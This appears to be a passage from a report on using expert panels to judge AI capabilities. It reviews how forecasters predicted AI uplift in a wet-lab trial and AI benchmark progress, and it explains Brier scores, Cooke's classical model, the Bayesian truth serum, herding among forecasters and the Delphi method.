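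Before the results of this trial were in, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares the median predictions with the outcome. The last column below shows the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it.

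| Share completing all three core tasks | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' prediction | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists' prediction | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Prediction of all 77 respondents | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Assumption of Hong and colleagues when planning | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' predictions fell between those of the other two groups. All three groups overestimated how many people using AI would succeed. The overall prediction was 27%, or about 21 of 77 people, but only four succeeded. The researchers who ran the trial had made the same mistake, even after consulting experts and running a pilot.

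It is less clear that the forecasters overrated AI itself. The trial had only nine successes in total, so the confidence interval for the ratio is wide, running from 0.24 to 2.62, and includes every ratio in the table. Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In a later analysis that combined data from all the tasks, they estimated that AI raised success on the core sequence by a factor of about 1.3, again with a wide range that included no benefit.

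Parry and colleagues point out that the virologists did worst despite knowing the most about this work. They greatly overrated novices, predicting that 30% would succeed without AI. But their predictions imply that AI would help by a factor of 1.3, the smallest predicted effect in the table and about the same as the estimate from the combined data. The match may be luck, since there were only 17 virologists and the differences between groups were not statistically significant. Still, an expert's answer to a panel question about how much AI helps people depends partly on what the expert believes about those people, so the answer can be badly wrong even if the expert is roughly right about AI.

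Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Working with AI seems to have lowered expectations, whereas METR's developers remained optimistic to the end. One possible reason is that the laboratory participants got clearer feedback. They could send DNA for sequencing and learn within 24 hours whether they had assembled it correctly, while developers had no such way to learn that a task had taken 20 minutes too long.

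The users may have become too pessimistic, though. In the cell-growing task, 69% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it, and those with AI got further at almost every recorded step of the other tasks. A participant whose experiment fails at the last step can easily overlook the AI's help with earlier steps.

### Forecasts of AI test scores

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 experts and superforecasters for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Most of the questions were about distant dangers, but 38 of the 172 had known answers by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises its September 2025 review of those answers.

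The AI results below cover three benchmarks (mathematics problems, general knowledge and reading long texts) and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Each percentage is the average probability a group gave to what later happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
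| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

One outcome with a probability of 25% would be unremarkable, but four are more of a concern, although the same general progress in AI drove them all, so they are not independent. Both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters did so by considerably more.

Domain experts may look well informed here only because they expect more progress in their own fields, which makes their forecasts more accurate when a field moves quickly but less accurate when it doesn't. On the climate questions, they predicted that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while superforecasters predicted 0.32 million and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts also expected cheaper green hydrogen than superforecasters did, and both groups were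 too optimistic. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

The median forecast was substantially more accurate than a typical individual's, which supports asking a group. But extending the current trend also beat individual forecasters, and the median did not clearly beat the trend.

A similar exercise tracked benchmark forecasts between 2021 and 2023 and again found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), machine-learning researchers were better calibrated by the second year, while superforecasters still underestimated progress. A standing panel could give its members the same chance to learn if they later find out the correct answers to some of its questions.

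### Three kinds of error

An expert can be wrong about AI because they haven't seen published results, because they misread their own experience, or because they extrapolate badly. Only the first two errors bear directly on a panel about current capabilities, because someone who underestimated how fast AI would improve after 2022 may still have judged the AI of 2022 accurately.

None of these cases clearly shows experts being wrong because they didn't know about published results. The virology study comes closest, but the results that contradicted its respondents were not yet public. Such ignorance is probably still common on any panel that covers many fields, and the OECD's organisers suspected it in their own experts. Organisers can reduce it by sending all the experts the same summary of recent results before they answer, but this helps less with capabilities that have no tests, because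 there is little to summarise.

The developers in METR's study are the clearest case of people misreading their own experience. This kind of error is the most worrying for a panel, because experience is the main thing experts can offer when nobody has run a test. More experience won't necessarily correct it, since the developers already had the best possible view of their own work. Logs of how long tasks took and how often AI's output was usable would probably help more than another month of use.

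The tournament errors were errors in extrapolating over time. Experts can make similar errors about the present when the field moves fast, because a panellist who last used AI seriously six months ago has to guess how much it has improved since.

METR's outside experts extrapolated differently. They were predicting the effect of existing tools, and earlier studies had found that AI made programmers 21% and 56% faster on small artificial tasks. If the experts relied on such studies, they knew the literature but applied it to a setting where it didn't hold. This kind of error does affect judgements of current AI, and organisers can't prevent it by giving experts more published results.

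### Whether experts usually overrate or underrate AI

Experts underestimated AI on every test described above, from school-level mathematics to virology, but overestimated how well developers and novices would do practical work with it. The contrast is sharpest in biology, where o3 did far better on a written test than experts had expected but was then among the models that gave novices no measurable advantage in completing the core laboratory tasks.

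This pattern matters because many capabilities without tests resemble practical work more than exams. A panel that rates them may tend to overrate AI, even if its members would underrate AI's next benchmark score. But the evidence for overrating comes from only two trials, both with models from 2025, and the laboratory trial left it unclear how much AI had helped. Both trials also measured how much AI improved people's work, which can differ from what a system can do alone. This evidence does not justify subtracting a fixed amount from every panel's answer.

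These cases may be well known because they surprised people. If METR had found that AI made developers 24% faster, as the developers had expected, far fewer people would have heard of the trial. Selection can also happen within a study. The biosecurity survey asked about 13 possible AI capabilities, and the institute highlighted one that AI had already reached and another that it had probably reached. The tournament review covered more indicators of AI progress than the four in its headline comparison.

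The objection is weaker for the laboratory trial, because its researchers registered their main outcome in advance and its forecasters answered before the results were known. It is also weaker for the tournament, because the institute scored every question that had an answer, including those that went as expected. Even if METR's first trial is an unusually bad case, it shows that skilled people can use AI for weeks and be wrong about whether it saves them time.

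These cases can't show how often that happens. To find out, a panel's organisers could choose a set of planned trials before anyone knows the results, record the members' predictions and publish every comparison with the results, including the unremarkable ones.

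## Calibration and how to score a panel without a test

The usual way to score a panel's probabilities against later results is the Brier score, which began in weather forecasting. It is the average squared gap between the probability an expert gave and what happened, counting a statement as 1 if it proves true and 0 if it proves false. Lower scores are better. An expert who gives 100% to every true statement and 0% to every false one scores 0, and an expert who always says 50% scores 0.25.

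### What goes into a Brier score

Suppose an expert gives 80% to each of ten statements, and six of them prove true. Each true statement adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and each false one adds (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. The average is (6 × 0.04 + 4 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.28, so the expert would have done slightly better by saying 50% every time.

The score has three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty + miscalibration − discrimination

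Uncertainty depends only on the share of statements that prove true. Here it is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, the score of someone who knew that 60% would prove true but couldn't tell which. Miscalibration is the squared gap between a stated probability and the share of statements given that probability that prove true, here (0.8 − 0.6)² = 0.04. Discrimination measures how much the share that proves true differs between statements an expert rates as likely and unlikely. It is zero here because this expert gave every statement the same probability.

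The two nurses who judged fever in 100 children, 30 of whom had one, show why the parts matter.

| | Uncertainty | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert who says 80% ten times | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.28 |
| Nurse who says 30% for every child | 0.21 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Nurse who says 90% for children with a fever and 60% for the rest | 0.21 | 0.255 | 0.21 | 0.255 |

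The nurse who separates the children perfectly gets a worse score than the one who can't tell them apart. A panel that published only its total score could likewise hide how well it tells cases apart.

Uncertainty also gives a fairer baseline than 0.25. GPT-3.5 solved 12 of the 16 PISA questions in the OECD's check, so anyone who said 75% every time would have scored 0.19. Experts would have had to beat that score to show they knew which questions were hard.

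Ten statements are too few to judge anyone, though. Even if each statement had an independent 80% chance of being true, six or fewer of the ten would be true about 12% of the time.

The Brier score also rewards honesty. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule strictly proper if forecasters get their best expected score only by stating what they believe. An expert who believes the probability is p but states q expects a Brier score of p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is lowest when q equals p. If the score were the gap between forecast and outcome instead of its square, an expert who believed 70% would expect a better score by saying 100% (0.30) than by saying 70% (0.42).

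### How well economists know their own uncertainty

Economists have been stating probabilities since 1968 in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia now runs. Every quarter, they spread their probability over several ranges for figures such as growth and inflation. In May 2024, for example, they gave an average probability of 40% that core inflation would be between 2.5% and 2.9% that year.

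The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024) describes a study that compared confidence with hit rates in 16,559 of the survey's forecasts. The forecasters were 53% confident but right only 23% of the time. Even when they were 100% confident, they were right only about two-thirds of the time. They were experienced and regularly found out how they had done, so feedback alone doesn't eliminate overconfidence. The sample is effectively smaller than 16,559, however, because everyone surveyed in a quarter predicts the same few figures, and one surprise can make dozens of forecasts wrong together.

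*Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024), a New York Fed analysis published on Liberty Street Economics, found more mixed results. It compares the squared errors of forecasts made between 1982 and 2022 with those implied by the forecasters' own probabilities. One to two years ahead, the squared errors were two to four times as large as implied, so typical errors were about 1.4 to 2 times as large as forecasters expected. Less than a year ahead, forecasters were somewhat underconfident. These estimates are imprecise, especially for inflation. The two studies also measure errors differently. If a forecaster favours 2.5% to 2.9% and inflation is 3.0%, that is a miss in the first study but only a small error in the second.

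Even though a panel on untested capabilities judges current AI, its members may be closer to the position of economists forecasting two years ahead than at short range. Economists do well at short range partly because much of the year's data is already in, and the panel has no similar data.

All of these calculations require a known outcome. A statement such as "AI can negotiate supply contracts as well as a purchasing manager" has no recorded outcome until somebody runs the trial. When there is no outcome, organisers can test members on other questions, wait for a test, score members against each other, or look for answers that are more popular than members expected.

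### Seed questions and Cooke's classical model

A seed question is one whose answer the organisers know or will soon know. In a study for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The answer was 200. An AI panel could use scores from a private benchmark or results from an unpublished trial in the same way.

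The best-known method for using seed questions is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke set out in 1991. Experts usually answer 10 to 15 seed questions along with the questions of interest. For each question, they give a median, a low value that they think the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, and a high value that they think it has a 5% chance of exceeding. If they are well calibrated, about 90% of the true answers will fall between their low and high values, with half of those on each side of the median.

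The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. It comes from the statistic

T = 2N × Σ s ln(s / p)

where N is the number of seeds, s is the share of true answers in each of the four intervals, and p is the expected share (5%, 45%, 45% and 5%). The larger T is, the lower the score, which analysts read from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. Suppose there are ten seeds and half of the true answers are below the medians. An expert with one true answer outside the low and high values scores 0.68. With four outside, evenly split between the two ends, the score is 0.10, and with six it is 0.002.

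An expert could become well calibrated by giving very wide ranges, so the model also has an information score, which rises as the expert concentrates probability on fewer values. Halving the width of the ranges roughly doubles this score. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, and experts below a calibration cut-off get no weight. The organisers choose the cut-off that gives the weighted panel its best score on the seeds.

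*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) analysed 49 studies with 530 experts. About three-quarters of the experts would fail the calibration test at the usual 5% level. Organisers had chosen them for their knowledge of the field, so anyone running a panel on AI capabilities shouldn't assume that members who say they are "90% sure" will be right 90% of the time.

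To check whether the weights work on new questions, Cooke and colleagues set them using about 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies because they gave narrower ranges. Their calibration scores averaged 0.43, against 0.54 for equal weights, though both are close to the 0.5 that a perfectly calibrated expert would average. With ten seed questions, each test used only two, so it could detect little except gross miscalibration.

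### The dispute over performance weights

Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked whether the weights encourage experts to answer each question honestly and whether the weights work on questions that weren't used to set them. On honesty, Cooke's answer is that the scoring rule is strictly proper in the long run, across many questions. This is a weaker guarantee than the Brier score's, which applies to each answer.

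The second question led to a long argument about method. Clemen removed one seed at a time, recalculated the weights and predicted the missing answer. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, object that this test is biased against performance weighting. Suppose a coin lands heads and tails equally often, but one expert gives heads an 80% chance and another gives it 20%. The experts deserve equal weight, and together they predict 50%. If an analyst leaves out one tail, the remaining tosses include one more head than tails, so the first expert gets four times the weight of the second. Their combined prediction then gives the missing tail only a 32% chance.

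Another objection is that Cooke's model wins when judged by its own formula. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that early comparisons judged the weights by the product of calibration and information, on the same seeds that had set them. Testing on separate seeds avoids the reuse of seeds, but the 42 wins still depend on Cooke's formula. A simpler measure provides some evidence for the model. Colson and Cooke cite an analysis of 62 studies in which the weighted panel's median was closer to the truth than the equally weighted panel's in 74% of out-of-sample predictions.

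Much of the benefit may come from asking experts how uncertain they are. Cooke and colleagues found that averaging experts' medians gave errors 1.46 times as large as combining their full probability distributions with equal weights and taking the median of the result. In the beef question, the experts' medians averaged 533, while the combined distributions had medians close to the true value of 200. Averaging medians gave errors 1.65 times as large as the best form of performance weighting, so performance weighting improved on equally weighted distributions by much less. An AI panel could get most of this gain by asking experts for distributions and weighting them equally.

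Weighting can also make a panel depend almost entirely on one poorly calibrated expert. In a study of political violence, one of 15 experts got 98% of the weight, although all 15 had calibration scores below 0.001. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, shows that such scores are often too low because the seeds are related. Eight of the 21 seeds in the political violence study were the numbers of terrorist attacks in different regions in 2016, so one unexpected surge could have made an expert wrong about all of them. Calleo estimated that the 18 to 21 seeds in each of three studies carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. Correcting for this raised the scores, but the political violence panel still scored as poorly calibrated.

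An AI panel would face the same problem if its ten seed questions were all about one new model's benchmark scores. If the model was unexpectedly good, every expert would look overconfident on all ten. A monthly panel could instead ask one seed question each time, which would give it 12 after a year, about different models and tasks. This would also be less work for members than answering them all at once.

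Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020), in *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments*, tried the classical model on questions about the Great Barrier Reef and concluded that performance weights can help, but that nobody can be sure in advance that they will. Equal weights seem safer for a new AI panel. The seed questions would still show readers and panel members how overconfident the panel is.

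### Scoring old answers when a test arrives

Organisers can also record the panel's probabilities now and score them once someone builds a test. The panel is then judged on the capability organisers care about, and members can't change their answers afterwards. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament did this with forecasts.

Unlike the tournament, a capability panel needs the systems it judges to remain available for later testing. A test built in 2028 must run on the system that members were judging in 2026, but by then the company may have withdrawn the model or changed the software around it. Organisers could ask some questions about models with publicly downloadable weights, and store a copy of each model with its tools and settings. These may not be the models people most want to know about, but testing them could still show how accurate the panel is.

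The larger problem is that easily scored capabilities tend to get tests first, which can make the panel look more accurate than it is. Organisers could reduce this bias by picking a few statements at random each year and paying for a proper trial of each, whatever the cost. Even three or four such trials would be better evidence of the panel's accuracy than a larger number that others had chosen for convenience. The trials are expensive, and their results may come too late to correct the answers policymakers are using now.

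### Scoring members on the panel's own answers

If the true answer may never be known, organisers can reward members for predicting other people's answers. In one version, called reciprocal scoring, members of one group predict the other group's forecasts. The idea is that if everyone expects the others to think carefully, the best way to predict their forecasts is to work out the true answer.

The 2024 survey *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* describes an experiment that randomly assigned people to three conditions: no incentive for accuracy, payment for accurate forecasts, or payment for predicting what a separate group of superforecasters would say. The people predicting superforecasters were significantly more accurate than those without an incentive, and only slightly less accurate than those paid for accuracy. They also spent as much time and consulted as many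 sources as the group paid for accuracy.

This shows that peer scoring can make people work harder, but the people they were predicting had a proven record. Members of an AI panel would be predicting colleagues whose accuracy on untested capabilities nobody knows. The method also penalizes members for using private knowledge. Suppose a member has seen an unpublished trial go badly and thinks a capability is only 20% likely, but expects the panel to say 60%. Under a squared-error rule, the member can expect a penalty of 0.16 for honestly answering 20% and no penalty for answering 60%.

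Readers can also mistake panelists' predictions about each other for beliefs about AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, November 2025) reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance that AI in 2030 would best match a "rapid" progress scenario, but respondents had actually predicted what percentage of the panel's members would choose each scenario at the end of 2030.

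*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the blogger titotal, shows how far an expert's probability for an outcome can be from the share of panellists they expect to report it. Suppose an expert believes there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. They expect 90% of panellists to report rapid progress if it happens, and 20% to report it if it doesn't. Their best prediction of the panellists' share is then 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. Under the same assumptions, an expert who predicted a share of 23% would believe there was only about a 4% chance of rapid progress. Other assumptions give different answers, so nobody can recover the experts' beliefs from the published figure.

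The respondents may not have answered the question as written either. It was three and a half pages long, mostly describing the scenarios, and at least one respondent later admitted misreading it. The report's footnote also described a different question, about the probability that panellists would choose a scenario.

By early December the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, had corrected the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The institute defended asking how panellists will vote, because anyone can count the votes even if people still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. It also said that the error had no large effect on the report's main findings, and titotal agreed that a problem with one of 18 questions didn't discredit the rest.

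The institute has a good reason for wanting a question it can score, but a panel about capabilities exists to find out what experts believe. As titotal suggests, organisers can ask experts what they believe about AI and, separately, how they expect their colleagues to answer.

### The Bayesian truth serum and surprisingly popular answers

Asking both questions also allows scoring with the Bayesian truth serum, which the psychologist and economist Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004. It gives a high score to answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. People who hold a view tend to give higher estimates of how common it is than people who don't. Under certain assumptions, members therefore get their best expected score by answering honestly, as long as everyone else does too.

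Suppose 100 panellists say whether an AI system can do a certain job. Thirty have seen an unpublished trial and say Yes. They know that few others have seen it, so they predict that 25% will say Yes. The other 70 say No and predict that 10% will say Yes.

For each answer, the truth serum compares the actual share with the geometric mean of the predicted shares. That mean is 13% for Yes and 85% for No, so the information scores are:

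- Yes: ln(0.30 / 0.13) ≈ 0.82
- No: ln(0.70 / 0.85) ≈ −0.20

Members also lose points for predicting the split badly. The 30 lose about 0.01, for a total of about 0.82, and the 70 lose about 0.15, for a total of about −0.35. The truth serum therefore rewards the 30 for disagreeing with the majority, whereas peer scoring would have pushed them towards the majority's answer.

The "surprisingly popular" rule uses the same information to choose an answer for the whole group. Here it chooses Yes, even though most members said No, because the 30% who said Yes is well above the average prediction of 14.5%. In 2017 Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy tested the rule on questions about US state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices. It made about a fifth fewer errors than majority voting. It typically succeeds on questions like whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania.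 Many people wrongly say Yes, but those who know the capital is Harrisburg also know that others will get it wrong.

The researchers could check the rule because all of those questions had known answers. On an untested capability, the 30 panellists might have seen a good trial, or they might be enthusiasts fooled by the same impressive demonstration. Either way, they would know they were in the minority, the others could underestimate how many of them there were, and the rule would choose Yes. Prelec's proof also assumes a large group whose members start from the same background beliefs, and a panel of 30 engineers, economists and doctors is unlikely to be such a group.

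A surprisingly popular answer is therefore better used to prompt questions than as the panel's verdict. If a minority is larger than expected, organisers can ask its members what they have seen.

### Does accuracy on tested capabilities carry over?

Seed questions and later tests both measure accuracy on questions whose answers can be checked. They help with untested capabilities only if experts who do well on those questions also do well on questions whose answers can't be checked.

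There is good evidence that some experts in a field are consistently better calibrated than others. Cooke and colleagues took each of their 49 studies and shuffled the answers to every question among the experts 1,000 times. If only luck separated the experts, the real panels would have looked like the shuffled ones. In 20 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was higher than in 95% of its shuffled versions, while chance would produce only two or three such studies. This shows only that skill carries over between seed questions in the same field and format. Analysts can seldom check whether it also carries over to the questions the experts were brought in to answer, because they rarely learn the true answers to those.

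Using benchmark scores as seeds could make an AI panel less accurate on practical work. In the trials with AI, experts underestimated AI's scores on tests but overestimated how much AI would help developers and laboratory novices. Panel members who learned from the seeds that they were too pessimistic might raise all their estimates. Whether domain experts or superforecasters deserved more weight also depended on the subject. In the tournament, the domain experts were closer on AI benchmarks but further off on carbon capture.

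Hemming and colleagues recommend seed questions that draw on the same knowledge as the main questions and have a similar format. For most untested capabilities, the closest match would be a practical trial with a measured result, such as how often an AI system completes a week of office work to a client's satisfaction. Such trials are far rarer than benchmark scores and cost more.

Organisers could test whether skill carries over from benchmark questions to practical trials by ranking panel members on their accuracy on the benchmark questions, then checking whether the same people did best on the trials. If the ranking didn't predict who did well on the trials, there would be little reason to use it to weight opinions about capabilities that have no test. Randomly mixing the two kinds of question would prevent this comparison. Calleo gives a similar warning about randomly splitting related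 seed questions, because experts then get credit for having been right about one shared surprise.

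## Herding and the number of independent opinions

If 40 panellists agree that an AI system can do a job, a reader may count 40 pieces of evidence when there are only two or three. The strength of the evidence depends on why the panellists agree, because experts can share a mistake, just as one surprise can affect several seed questions.

### Why experts agree

Suppose all 40 members of a panel say that AI can plan a company's deliveries better than its staff can. They may all have read the same published trial. People who read the same good evidence ought to reach similar answers, but the panel then adds little to the trial, and a flaw in the trial could make all 40 members wrong.

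Panel members may have learned from one another. If one member runs an unpublished trial and tells the rest, everyone's answer improves, but the panel's result still rests on one trial. Learning works badly when people see each other's answers without the reasons. Suppose the 40 members of a panel answer in turn, and the first two say Yes on weak evidence. The third has equally weak evidence for No, but may sensibly decide that two hints outweigh one and say Yes too. Everyone after that can reason the same way, in which case the panel's total leaves out what the last 38 members know. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch described this process in 1992 and called it an informational cascade.

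Some members may answer to protect their reputations. A member who privately doubts the claim might say Yes because being wrong alone is more embarrassing than being wrong along with others. Herding means moving one's answer toward what others say for reasons other than the information they supply. It is a problem because the panel no longer records what its members believe.

Similar training can also produce agreement. Forty machine-learning researchers could all overlook the same practical obstacle, such as the rules on drivers' working hours, without ever speaking to each other. Better incentives won't help, because no member has behaved badly. The organisers have to recruit people with different training, and even that may not be enough. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and found that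 superforecasters, AI experts and the public had all expected slower progress. AI experts came closest, but mixing the three groups would not have removed the error.

### How many opinions a panel contains

Suppose each expert's errors have the same typical size, and r is the average correlation between two experts' errors. If r is 0, one expert's error says nothing about another's. If r is 1, they always make the same error. The effective number of opinions is how many fully independent experts would give an average as precise as the panel's:

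effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

where n is the number of panellists. With 40 experts and a correlation of 0.3, this is 40 / (1 + 39 × 0.3) = 40 / 12.7, or about 3.

| Average correlation of errors | 10 experts | 40 experts | 1,000 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 40 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 8.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

However many experts join, the effective number of independent opinions can't exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation between experts. If r is 0.3, going from 40 experts to 1,000 raises the effective number only from 3.1 to 3.3. Keeping the panel at 40 but choosing experts so that r falls to 0.2 raises it from 3.1 to 4.5.

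When experts' errors are correlated, a panel is less precise than its size suggests. If each expert is typically off by 20 percentage points, the average of 40 independent experts would be off by about 3 points. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, the average would be off by about 11. A margin of error that treats the 40 answers as independent would therefore be far too narrow.

Organisers need to know the experts' errors to estimate r. Seed questions can supply these, but ten questions give only a rough estimate. The spread of answers can't replace them, because experts can agree closely and still be far from the truth. *Experts' earning forecasts* (2004) found that analysts' earnings forecasts for large American companies were off by about ten times as much as they differed from each other. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.99, so 40 such analysts count as about one independent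 opinion. The paper attributed the gap to copying, but analysts who all relied on a company's optimistic statements would produce the same gap without copying anyone.

A panel can give a good reading even when its effective number is low. Suppose the 40 experts above share what they know, so that each expert's typical error falls from 20 points to 12 while the correlation rises from 0.3 to 0.8. The effective number drops from 3.1 to 1.2, yet the typical error of the panel's average falls slightly, from 11.3 points to 10.8. Keeping the experts apart to preserve their independence would have given a slightly worse answer.

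### Reputation can push experts together or apart

Economists have two main explanations of how reputation distorts forecasts, and they predict opposite distortions. In *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Scharfstein and Stein (1990) assume that the audience can't tell good forecasters from bad ones. Good forecasters tend to agree because they pick up real signals about the same world, while bad ones pick up noise and scatter. The audience therefore treats agreement as a sign of ability, and if everyone turns out to be wrong, it blames bad luck. A forecaster with unusual information therefore has a reason to keep quiet about it.

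The other explanation treats forecasting as a contest. Suppose 20 forecasters all honestly expect growth of 2.0%, and only the most accurate one gets into the newspapers. If they all say 2.0%, each has a one-in-20 chance of winning. If one says 2.6% instead, that forecaster wins whenever growth exceeds 2.3%. If that happens one year in five, exaggerating makes the forecaster four times as likely to win. Laster, Bennett and Geoum found in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (1999) that the forecasters who gained most from publicity strayed furthest from the consensus, as this model predicts.

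Skill could also affect who follows the crowd. In a study of mutual funds summarised by the CFA Institute (2019), the 10% of funds that followed other institutions' trades most closely earned 2.28% a year less than the 10% that most often went against them. This fits the idea that less skilled managers copy others to hide their lack of skill, but joining popular trades late could also lower returns regardless of skill.

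Conformity is probably a bigger risk than exaggeration for a panel on untested capabilities. A contest can reward exaggeration only once there is a result, and most of the panel's questions won't have one soon. Until then, colleagues can judge a member only by whether the answer sounds sensible to them. But a member with a newsletter or a company to promote may gain from a bold answer.

### How economists test for herding

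Forecasters who hide their disagreement with the consensus make errors that follow a pattern. Suppose the consensus for inflation is 2%, and a forecaster who believes 4% says 3% to stay near the crowd. Inflation is then more likely to end up above 3% than below it. Bernhardt and colleagues published a test for this pattern in 2006. It averages two figures: the share of forecasts above the consensus that proved too high, and the share of forecasts below the consensus that proved too low. If forecasts are honest, the average should be about 50%. A lower average suggests herding, and a higher one suggests exaggerated disagreement. An unexpected boom that makes nearly all forecasts too low hardly changes the average, because it reduces the first share and raises the second.

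*Do US macroeconomic forecasters exaggerate their differences?* (Clements, 2015) applied the test to forecasts of growth and inflation. Forecasters seemed to exaggerate their differences except at the shortest horizon, where they seemed to herd. Pierdzioch, Ruelke and Stadtmann applied it to forecasts of how many new homes builders would start, and also found that forecasters scattered away from the consensus. In Canada and the United States, forecasts were less accurate when forecasters scattered more. *Herding and anchoring in macroeconomic forecasts* (Broughton and Lobo, 2018) found that forecasters of an index of American manufacturing also scattered away from the consensus, and suggested that they gain from having the single best forecast of the month.

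Stock analysts may behave differently. Jegadeesh and Kim (2010), in *Do Analysts Herd?*, found that share prices react more strongly when an analyst's new recommendation moves away from the consensus than when it moves closer. That makes sense if investors believe that analysts normally stay near the consensus and depart from it only when they know something others don't. *Do financial analysts herd* instead tested whether earnings forecasts bunch together more tightly as more analysts cover a company, and found strong evidence that analysts have an incentive to herd.

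However, ordinary noise can look like either herding or exaggeration. If a careless calculation makes a forecaster's answer too high one month, the next month's answer will probably be closer to the consensus. An economist who studies revisions will suspect herding because the forecaster moved toward the consensus, while one who studies errors will suspect exaggeration because the first answer was above the consensus and too high. *Assessing the Evidence of Macro-Forecaster Herding* (Clements, 2014) showed that a simple model of this kind of noise can explain why tests on the same forecasters conflict. A forecaster who gets last month's data late will also seem to copy the colleagues who already had it.

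In *Herding in the foreign exchange market*, the largest recent study of exchange-rate forecasts, Allayioti and Garratt examined monthly forecasts for nine currencies between 1995 and 2024, with an average of 40 to 50 forecasters per currency. When they compared revisions with the current consensus, 86% of cases suggested herding. But forecasters can't have seen that consensus when they answered, and the figure fell to 44% when the researchers used the previous one. A test based on errors found neither herding nor exaggeration in 51% of cases, and most of the rest suggested exaggeration. Greater uncertainty made little difference, although theorists often expect people to copy more when they know less. Allayioti and Garratt concluded that most differences between forecasters come from different views and noise.

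Economists have not shown that expert forecasters generally herd, and they may also have overestimated how much forecasters deliberately exaggerate. An AI panel therefore can't take a standard correction from this work. It also can't run the error test on its main questions, because nobody knows the true answers.

### What anonymity changes

Anonymity should weaken the motives to conform and to stand out, because a panellist gains little reputation from either if readers can't connect answers with names. It doesn't reduce the influence of shared evidence or similar training, and panellists may still talk to each other before they answer.

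The Survey of Professional Forecasters is a partial check because it publishes individual answers without names. Clements used its forecasts and still found apparent exaggeration. Either anonymity doesn't stop forecasters from trying to stand out, perhaps because they give their clients the same numbers, or much of the apparent exaggeration is noise. Noise is the more likely explanation because of a problem with the tests that Clements himself raised, discussed later.

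Anonymity also prevents readers from seeing who keeps being wrong or who works for the company whose model they are rating. Organisers could reduce this problem by giving each member a permanent code, so that readers can follow one person's answers over the years without knowing who it is.

### The Delphi method

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to get the benefits of discussion without the pressure of a meeting. A typical exercise works like this:

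1. The organisers send every expert the same questions.
2. Each expert answers privately, often with reasons.
3. A facilitator summarises the answers, usually as a median and the range of the middle half. In some versions, experts outside that range must explain why.
4. The experts read the anonymous summary and may change their answers.
5. The facilitator repeats the process until answers stop changing much, usually after two to four rounds, and reports the final median.

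Moving toward the group's median does not obviously make the group more accurate. Suppose five experts say that an AI system would complete 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 90% of a set of tasks. The median is 40%. If they all move halfway toward it, their answers become 30%, 35%, 40%, 45% and 65%. The answers are much closer together, but the median is still 40%. It improves only if the experts who are wrong move further than those who are right, and some of them cross the old median.

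*The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviewed the controlled experiments on Delphi groups. The groups beat a simple average of individual answers in 12 of 16 comparisons, tied in two and lost in two. Against ordinary discussion groups, they won in five of eight comparisons, tied in two and lost in one. This is encouraging, but these counts don't show how large the differences were, and many of the experiments put general-knowledge questions to students, who have little specialist knowledge to exchange.

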